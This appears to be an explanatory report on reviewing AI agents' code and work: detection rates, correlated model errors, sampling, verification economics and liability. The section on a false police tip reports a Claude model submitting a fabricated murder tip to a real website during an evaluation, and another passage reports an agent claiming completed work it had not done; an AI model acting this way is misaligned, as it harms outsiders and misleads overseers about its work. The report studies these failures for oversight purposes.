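Other studies give very different detection rates, mainly because they used different kinds of errors. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models on short programs, each with a written requirement. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 agent-written fixes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used real changes with known defects, but tested older models.

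| What the AI reviewed | Errors found | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs, some with planted bugs | About 99% | 4–6% |
| Open-source changes with a known bug | 72% (best reviewer) | Not measured |
| Fixes that had already passed tests | 22–55% | 6–20% |
| Open-source changes, older models | About 33% (best reviewer) | Not measured |

The third row is probably closest to what an AI reviewer faces at a company that runs tests first, because tests remove the easier errors. It may be too pessimistic, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. But two of the three authors work for a firm that builds an AI review gate, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

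Even an imperfect AI reviewer could save people a lot of reading. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, 10 of which contain a serious error. An AI reviewer like the best one in the third row, which finds 55% of the errors and rejects 6% of the correct changes, would reject five or six faulty changes and about 59 correct ones. If people examined only the rejected changes, they would read about 65 instead of 1,000, but four or five serious errors would reach users without human review.

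Useful comments are a poor sign of how many defects a reviewer catches. In a study by Pereira and colleagues, other AI models rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool detected only 8% of the known defects. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, a study of 1.02 million pull requests, found that agents' involvement was associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

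### Whether AI reviewers miss the same errors as AI authors

An AI reviewer adds little if it misses the same errors as the author. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that, in the worst case, two models are about as likely to both miss an error as one model is to miss it. Asking the same reviewer again is unlikely to help much. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the strongest model's reviews, and none of its verdicts changed.

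A model can often find errors in its own work when someone asks it to look for them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned each of 89 pieces of AI-written code with proven security flaws to the model that had written it. The models recognised 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. The request mentioned security and every piece had a flaw, so the models might find fewer in an ordinary review.

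*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of two models as author and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and returned a final program instead of comments. The table shows how often that program was correct.

| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
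| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but GPT-5.5 made Claude's worse, breaking 13 correct programs and fixing only 3 faulty ones. The reviewer's ability seems to matter more than whether it is a different model from the author, because a different model should always have been the better reviewer if shared blind spots were the main problem. A company that lets a reviewing agent rewrite code also needs to check the rewrite.

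*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found some benefit from mixing models. Two reviews by the author's own model found 42.7% of the 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the different model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from the different model being a better reviewer rather than from the mixing.

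A formula helps to separate the two effects. If two reviewers each miss a share p of errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used a more general version to study 15 models judging whether factual claims were true. The models' mistakes had a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two code reviewers each miss 30% of errors, the formula gives 16.6% missed by both at the higher correlation and 14.5% at the lower one, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. If each reviewer misses only 20%, the share missed by both is 9.8% even at the higher correlation, so in this example using more accurate reviewers helps more than using reviewers from different families.

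The benefit of mixing model families was also small. When the two models came from the same family, both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method of reading the models' judgments, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. These results come from factual claims and measurements of the models' internal activity, so the figures for code could differ.

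*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more accurate models also tend to overlap more. Suppose two model reviewers each miss 10% of errors instead of 30%, while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.26 to 0.6. The share of errors that both miss would fall from 14.5% to 6.4%. But the second reviewer would miss 64% of what the first one missed, up from 48%, so it would be less useful as a backup.

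*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges also favour models similar to themselves. For code, *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that this bias was small and largely reflected a preference for well-documented programs. But documentation can mislead a reviewer. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. Using several models would not have helped, since they all made the same mistake. Nobody had set out to mislead the models in this case, but an attacker could do so deliberately.

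### Style, shared knowledge and accountability

Programs called linters and formatters already enforce most rules about layout and naming, and agents can also enforce less mechanical conventions. Judging whether code will be easy to maintain is harder. In Yang and colleagues' data, the odds of catching bugs that affected maintainability were 2.7 times as high for people as for AI reviewers, though people were worse at catching severe bugs. The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that review tools identified only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Monperrus replies that people should settle design questions in documents and dedicated meetings, because they rarely settle them in code review.

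He also expects agents to share knowledge better than a busy colleague, by explaining any part of the code on request and updating the documentation with every merge. He concedes that teams would lose the informal conversations in which people pass on unwritten knowledge, and recommends replacing them with mentoring, design discussions and pair programming.

Many teams may already be losing these conversations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes made without AI.

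Keeping human review only for high-risk work could make that work less safe by shrinking the pool of qualified reviewers. The people who can judge a dangerous change to a company's payments code learned the system partly by reading routine changes to it. If agents review all the routine changes, these people get less practice and newcomers get none. The company could have people read some routine changes as training, which would take far fewer hours than reading all of them.

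On accountability, Monperrus points out that automated tests and security scanners already block releases without a named person answering for each verdict. He would govern agent reviewers the same way, and would have companies deal with ethical questions, such as whether a change invades users' privacy, when they decide what to build. He acknowledges that it is still unclear who should be liable when an agent approves a change that causes harm.

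One reasonable answer is to hold a manager responsible for the rules rather than a reviewer for each change. The manager would decide which changes can skip human review, how many to sample and when to stop the agents. This may be fairer than blaming a reviewer who had 50 changes to approve and time to read only 10, and it fits Jarmak's advice to assign responsibility only to people with control. This arrangement would not satisfy a law that requires a named person to approve each decision.

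### Tests and formal proof

Tests are easy to repeat, but they check only what somebody thought to test. Shen and colleagues found that stronger tests rejected 18.6% of the agent-written fixes that had passed a widely used benchmark's own tests. Farrag examined the code released with an earlier study of AI reviewers and found that the tests for one set of programs defined their checks but never ran them, so a faulty program could pass. An agent's own statement that it has finished is even weaker evidence. Jarmak describes a model that submitted its work as complete in every trial but had solved only 44% of the tasks.

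A formal proof covers every case instead of a few examples. The author writes the claim and the argument in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker checks that each step follows from earlier ones. For example, a team of agents could write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

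The checker validates every step of the agents' argument, so nobody would have to read it to know that it is valid. People would still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as Fermat's Last Theorem, whether its definitions of terms such as "power" are the usual ones, and whether the proof uses any extra assumptions. If someone had mistakenly required n to be greater than 2 and less than 3, no whole number would qualify, and the checker would accept a very short proof of a theorem that covers no cases. But a mathematician can read a statement of a few lines in minutes. The many definitions used only inside the proof need much less scrutiny, because if the checker accepts the proof, a mistake in one of them cannot make the final theorem false.

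For ordinary software, writing the right statement is much harder. To rule out the billing error, someone would have to state that no customer ever pays twice for the same purchase. Trying to prove this for the whole system would reveal the problem, because the nightly program would make the proof fail. But if they stated only that every retry of a charge reuses its key, the checker would accept the proof and some customers would still pay twice. They would also have to assume something about how the bank behaves, which a proof about the company's code cannot confirm.

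Formal proof still requires people who know the system, but they spend their time on requirements instead of code. A good statement of the requirements can be reused, since agents can prove again that the code meets it after each change without anyone rereading the code. Many kinds of work, such as legal advice, have no equivalent to formal proof. Reid and colleagues point out that long-range plans have no known right answer to check against.

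### AI help for human judges

People and AI can also divide the judging. In the Google DeepMind study described above, Jain and colleagues had an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, they used the human vote instead. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences and people on 71.3%, so combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

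The raters' accuracy reached 91.3% when they could see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. When they also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As the raters gained practice, evidence alone stopped improving their accuracy, and help that pushed them towards an answer reduced it.

Under this arrangement, people had to judge only 15% of the sentences. But the published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them were in the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident, where no human judgment could correct them. Calling in a person only when the AI is uncertain, which is one part of Monperrus's proposal, would therefore have missed more than half of the errors in this study.

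The results suggest giving code reviewers evidence they can check quickly instead of a verdict. One model in Farrag's study rejected a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and showed that the program would repeat the same step forever when given 35 and 21. A person can confirm that by running the program once with those numbers, which is much faster than searching for the fault. For the billing change, useful evidence would be a list of every other program that reads the word "failed".

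### Reading fewer changes

A company can also keep human review but use it on fewer changes. As the earlier example of 3,000 changes showed, reading only the riskiest tenth can catch more harmful changes than reading everything, if most of the harmful ones are in that tenth. But it is hard to tell which changes are risky before anyone has read them.

Fixed rules are the simplest method. A rule that sends every change in the payments code to a payments engineer would have caught the billing change, even if every AI reviewer had rated it safe with high confidence. Such rules waste some time on harmless changes and miss dangerous ones in places nobody thought were important. Yang and colleagues recommend more careful human review of changes that are large or that mix several kinds of work, because AI reviewers find fewer bugs in them. Jarmak suggests giving each kind of check to the simplest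 mechanism that can do it. A formatting tool would check the layout and tests would check known behaviour, leaving people more time for what neither can check.

A company can also limit how many changes each reviewer receives. If six reviewers each accept at most ten changes a day and agents submit 66, six changes wait until the next day, or the agents pause until the queue is shorter. The limit doesn't speed up careful review, but it prevents reviews from becoming careless without the company noticing.

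Releasing a change in stages, with the option to withdraw it, reduces the harm from errors that nobody caught before release. Suppose a faulty change would charge 1% of customers twice. If the company releases it to all 100,000 customers, 1,000 of them pay twice. If it starts with 2,000 customers, 20 do, and the company can withdraw the change and refund them. This works only if somebody notices the error before the next stage. The double charges don't happen until the nightly billing program runs, and customers might not complain for weeks, so a trial of a few hours would not reveal the problem. An automatic comparison of charges with purchases would reveal it the next morning, but someone who knows the system has to think of setting it up.

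### What a sample can detect

A medical service could combine several of these methods. For example, an AI could issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each prescription after it is issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

If a share r of decisions are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include at least one error is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a review finds no errors. This rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, and a review would have only a 5% chance of finding no errors if it were the true rate.

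| Cases reviewed | Chance of an error if 1% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong | If 0.01% are wrong | Highest plausible rate if none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% | 0.1% |

After 500 patients without an error, the physician could be fairly confident that fewer than 6 prescriptions in 1,000 are wrong. That may be enough for mild skin treatments but would not be enough for changes to a payments system, where one serious error in 1,000 could be very expensive. At an error rate of one in 1,000, 500 reviews would include no errors 61% of the time.

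These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half, she needs about twice as many cases for the same confidence. Planted errors also measure her detection rate much better than a random sample does. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one would change her measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

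A weekly sample is more useful for noticing that the AI's error rate has changed. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, and the physician checks 50 and investigates if she finds at least three errors. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, she would find that many by chance in only about 1.4% of weeks. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 5%, she has a 46% chance of noticing each week, so it takes her about two weeks on average. She could then stop the AI, but it would already have written about 100 wrong prescriptions. She would have seen only about five of them, so patients would have received most of them.

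Evidence from a period of full review also applies only to the kind of decision that people reviewed. Jarmak recommends expanding agents' authority one type of action at a time, not treating success at one type as evidence about another, and always requiring approval for some actions. On this view, 500 good acne prescriptions would not justify letting an AI prescribe heart medicine. A new version of the AI raises a similar problem, because the earlier reviews covered only the old version. The payments group in the earlier example can check 30 changes a day, so it would need more than three weeks to review 500, and by then the company might have switched to a newer model.

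## Whether a shortage of reviewers slows deployment or makes it less safe

A shortage of reviewers slows deployment only if someone requires review; otherwise, it makes deployment less safe. In an earlier example, a payments group can check 30 changes a day and agents submit 45. If the company requires a review before every merge, the queue grows by 15 changes a day. If it doesn't, all 45 changes reach customers, including 15 that no one has reviewed.

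A shortage of reviewers slows deployment at some companies and makes it less safe at others. Review slowed at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, while the company that doubled its output merged more changes that no person had reviewed. Catalini and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that competition pushes firms towards shipping work that no one has read.

### Two costs and four kinds of work

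Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate is the price of having an agent do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is the price of having a person confirm that the result is right. An MIT Sloan article describes the cost to automate as falling steeply and the cost to verify as a "stubborn plateau".

The cost to verify a task is

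c = w·t/S,

where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S is her stock of experience. A coding error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up can take years to reveal itself. The formula charges the wage for the whole wait, although the reviewer doesn't spend it working, because the paper treats her as answerable for the result until the truth is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting.

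But experts also cost more. If a reviewer earns $100 an hour, it takes 40 hours for the truth to become clear, and S is 10, verification takes 4 hours and costs $400. A reviewer with twice the experience would need only 2 hours, which would cost $200 at the same wage but $500 at $250 an hour. Catalini and colleagues think this could make the most demanding work too expensive to verify, even where people are able to verify it.

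A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than a worker. It verifies the result if checking costs less than the most it is willing to pay, its verification budget. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The examples in the last two rows are illustrative.

| Zone | Is an agent cheaper than a worker? | Can the firm afford to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | A short piece of code that a person can check in seconds |
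| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | A codebase that passes every test but hides a security flaw |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe in an old house |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Settling a long feud between business partners |

The verifiable share is the paper's term for the proportion of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, agents can do 60 cheaply and the firm can afford to verify 50, including 40 of the agents' 60. The verifiable share is 40%, and the other 20 tasks that agents can do cheaply are in the Runaway Risk Zone. If agents improve until they can do 90 tasks cheaply, those might include 48 of the 50 that the firm can afford to verify. The verifiable share would then rise to 48%, but the Runaway Risk Zone would grow from 20 tasks to 42. Better agents can therefore increase both safe and unsafe deployment, even if the reviewers lose no skill.

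Unverified work does harm only when it departs from what people wanted. The model multiplies the amount of unverified work by the share that departs in this way, so 1,000 unread changes from a very reliable agent may do less damage than 100 from an unreliable one.

### Why a firm would skip a review worth doing

Suppose a review costs $50 and prevents an error in 1% of changes. Each error that escapes costs the firm $1,000 in repairs and lost business, and costs customers and other outsiders $9,000. On average, a review saves the firm $10 and outsiders $90. The firm is therefore $40 better off skipping the review, even though the total savings are twice the review's cost.

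Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a general model of a firm's profits. In their model, as the amount of harm a firm has to pay for approaches zero, its verification budget falls to the minimum it can get away with. The firm also verifies less when its agents are more reliable and more when it deploys more of them. The growth in agent work therefore gives firms some reason to spend more on review, but only in proportion to the losses they bear.

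Two other problems discourage firms from verifying agents' work carefully. Verification produces tools and records of past failures that competitors can learn from without paying for them. And if customers can't tell verified work from unread work, a careful firm can't charge more for it, so cheaper and less careful competitors may drive it out. Most firms also can't replace review with thorough testing before release. Mitchell and colleagues note that testing an agent's behaviour over many steps costs far more than testing a system that gives a single response, and that most deployers can't afford to do it reliably.

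Still, skipping a review is sometimes the right choice. If agents improve and a human review prevents an error in only 0.2% of changes, it costs $50 a change but saves the firm and outsiders a combined $20. AI review can also reduce the conflict between the firm's interests and those of outsiders. Suppose it costs $3 a change and prevents half of the errors that a person would prevent. The firm would buy it without outside pressure, because it saves the firm $5 a change. Adding a human review would then prevent an error in only 0.5% of changes, so its combined benefit would be $50, equal to its cost. But if an error cost outsiders $90,000 instead of $9,000, the combined benefit of the human review would be $455, and the firm's share would still be only $5.

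*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which owners can buy too much verification. When every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner earns less from verification than expected. A small coordinated cut in verification would benefit society if agents posed no risk to the wider economy. When they do pose such a risk, verification also protects others, and society gains from moving some spending from AI capacity to verification. The case for pushing firms to review more is strongest where their errors hurt outsiders.

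### How far verification depends on human time

The model's most important assumption is that verification continues to depend on human time while automation gets cheaper with computing power. This is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check that software can do, such as running a test, as part of doing the task, and reserve "verification" for whatever people can't yet measure. If agents took over nine-tenths of what reviewers do now, the remaining tenth would still depend on human time. The size of that remainder matters in practice, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

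The paper describes work that people can easily check without understanding how an AI did it, such as a mathematical proof. It also accepts that firms will use AI to verify AI, and that the cost of doing so will fall towards zero. But it argues that the AI doing the work and the AI checking it will share blind spots, and assumes that agents will therefore drift from people's intentions much faster than they would under human verification.

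The evidence on shared errors is less alarming, since the best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' test caught most of the bugs that people had missed. In the Runaway Risk Zone, the firm can't afford human verification, so the realistic alternative to AI review is no review at all. Compared with no review, an AI reviewer that catches 55% of errors cuts the number that escape by more than half. The false confidence that worries Catalini and colleagues would cancel this benefit only if it led the firm to ship more than about 2.2 times as many changes as it otherwise would. That could happen, given how fast the volume of agent work has grown.

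The time it takes to learn whether an agent's work was correct is also a questionable measure of how much work verification takes. The double charges in the billing example could have gone unnoticed for weeks, but an engineer who knew the system could have found the error in a minute. The delay is a better indication of how long an error can keep doing harm, and automatic monitoring can shorten it without adding reviewers.

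The model also assumes that unverified agent work adds no value. If 99 in 100 unread changes are sound, this assumption is much too pessimistic and overstates the economic damage from a shortage of reviewers. The paper only sketches its results on firms' incentives and leaves the full formal treatment to a later version.

The argument about incentives doesn't depend on these assumptions, however. Even if cheaper methods have already caught most errors, a firm has a reason to skip human review whenever the review costs more than the firm itself would save.

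### A false tip to the police

An AI agent's mistake can affect people who have no dealings with the company that runs it. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. On 18 July, Claude filled out the site's form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

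The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than two and a half months later. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar incidents as having had "minimal real-world impact".

The harm stayed small because the tip was marked as spam. If it had gone through, detectives might have spent days on it and a grieving family might have had false hope. The police still had to search their records, and *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that officials met with Anthropic's representatives. The police got nothing in return for these risks, because the exercise was for Anthropic's benefit.

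The incident is not evidence of a shortage of reviewers. None of these accounts suggests that Anthropic had planned to have a person check each form and couldn't find anyone. Anthropic could have prevented the tip without reviewers by blocking the model from submitting forms on real websites. A review of the finished work would have come too late, because any harm began when Claude pressed "submit".

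The case does show why outsiders can't count on a company's fear of the consequences of its mistakes. The police learned of the tip only because Anthropic disclosed it. The company then faced bad publicity and had to notify the affected agencies and brief the White House. A less open company might have avoided all of this by saying nothing. Penalties that fall only on companies that report their errors could therefore discourage companies from looking for errors.

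### Making firms bear the cost

In the example with the $50 review, the firm would choose to review if an escaped error cost it more than $5,000. It already loses $1,000 from such an error, so it would have to bear another $4,000, or about 44% of the outsiders' loss. The table uses illustrative figures to compare ways of making the firm bear that additional loss.

| Arrangement | What a review saves the firm | Does the firm review? |
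|---|---|---|
| The firm bears only its own losses | $10 | No |
| Outsiders recover 30% of their losses in court | $37 | No |
| Outsiders recover 60% | $64 | Yes |
| Insurance covers everything at a flat premium | $0 | No |
| The insurer takes $70 off the premium for each reviewed change | $70 | Yes |
| The firm compensates customers, who bear a third of outsiders' losses | $40 | No |
| The reviewer who signs off takes all the blame | $10 | No |
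| A regulator detects 1% of unread approvals and fines the firm $3,000 for each | $40 | No |

Legal liability is the most direct method. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for expert verification in fields such as health care and finance, where failures are expensive for the firm responsible. But the law doesn't cover every loss. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for defective software without proof of fault, but it covers harm such as injury and damaged property, not the purely financial loss of a customer who pays twice. And if the $9,000 consists of 3,000 customers losing $3 each, hardly any of them will sue.

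Liability high enough to make a firm review its changes may still not make it wait for a reviewer. Suppose outsiders recover 60% of their losses and each change is worth $80 to the firm. If a reviewer is free, the firm pays the $50 for a review, because skipping it would cost the firm an average of $64. If no reviewer is free and the queue is growing without limit, the firm can hold the change and earn nothing, or ship it unreviewed and make an average profit of $16. Shipping it would cost outsiders an average of $36 after compensation, leaving the firm and outsiders together $20 worse off on average. A shortage can therefore make deployment less safe even where liability works fairly well. Holding the change isn't always better, though. If it were worth $200, the firm and outsiders together would be better off on average if the firm shipped it unreviewed.

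Insurance can weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to review. With a flat premium, the firm loses nothing extra when an error gets through. A premium that depends on review works better, and malpractice insurers can already charge doctors more for riskier kinds of practice. Catalini and colleagues propose compulsory insurance for agents above a certain level of autonomy, or financial reserves in proportion to the harm they could do. They also expect some companies to guarantee their agents' results and pay if an agent fails. Insurers would first need standard incident reports and records of what agents did. To offer a discount for review, they would also need to know whether a reviewer read the change or just clicked "approve", which employers often can't tell. The largest risks may be too big for private insurers to cover.

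Customers can demand compensation in their contracts. Many cloud-computing companies refund part of the bill when their service goes down. A large bank could ask for the same when an agent's change corrupts its records, and insist on human review of every change to the software it uses. But a refund is usually small compared with the customer's loss, and an individual who buys an app can't negotiate its terms. Contracts also don't protect people who aren't customers, such as the Philadelphia police, who had no agreement with Anthropic that covered false tips.

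### Blame without the means to check

Professional sign-off puts a named person's reputation behind the work, as when an engineer signs the plans for a bridge. Catalini and colleagues think clients will increasingly pay for a doctor or engineer to guarantee work done by an AI agent. This guarantee works only if the professional has time to check the work and the power to refuse to sign.

If a reviewer must sign off 50 changes in an eight-hour day and each takes half an hour to review, she can read only 16. She signs the other 34 unread. If a proper review would prevent an error in 1% of those, one such error gets through about every three working days. Her employer saves $1,700 a day on review and can point to her signature when something goes wrong. Naito uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility without having real control. Putting more blame on the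 reviewer wouldn't give her time to read the other 34 changes, but holding her employer responsible instead would give it a reason to reduce her workload.

Scientific peer review shows how expert approval can become less reliable when there is too much to review, although peer reviewers usually have less to lose than an engineer who signs her name. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. About one in twenty papers accepted at two other computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Mistakes in peer review can also hurt people outside the field. In 2020, the World Health Organization paused part of a large drug trial because of a published paper based on data that nobody could verify.

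Legal duties of oversight don't depend on anyone proving a loss. The EU AI Act's rules on competent overseers do not yet apply, but several US states are also introducing oversight duties for government agencies. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) mentions Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, whose frameworks include measures such as inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. Spatola warns that a law can require a person to be present without ensuring that they exercise any judgment. In his research, people came to rely more on AI systems that gave them direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. An agency that rewards its staff for speed could make this worse while still complying with the law. He recommends testing whether reviewers can still detect an AI's failures after they have used it for a while,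 a requirement that would be harder to meet by simply signing off on the AI's work.

Jarmak argues that checking a change has to be less burdensome for the reviewer than accepting it uncritically. In studies he cites, people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. An employer that faces liability could therefore give its reviewers better evidence instead of threatening them with punishment. He cautions that nearly all the oversight research he draws on predates agents that work for long periods on their own.

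### When the rule holds

If a legal duty ensures real review, a shortage of reviewers slows deployment. Hiring helps only temporarily if the work keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the total reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing that growth helps much more, so he proposes limiting how much material enters review. The limit would be based on features anyone can count, such as pages or claims, so that applying it doesn't itself require expert judgment.

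Some institutions already limit how much people can submit. Naito reports that in 2026 one major preprint server, where researchers post papers before formal review, restricted each person to two submissions a month. Such limits delay good work along with bad, and a well-funded applicant may get around them. Institutions that must examine whatever the public sends them have less freedom to set limits. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

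A company that uses agents to write its own software is in a better position, because it decides how much work reaches its reviewers. In the payments example, it can have its agents submit 30 changes a day instead of 45. The company itself then bears the loss of 15 changes a day, and can compare it with the cost of training another reviewer.
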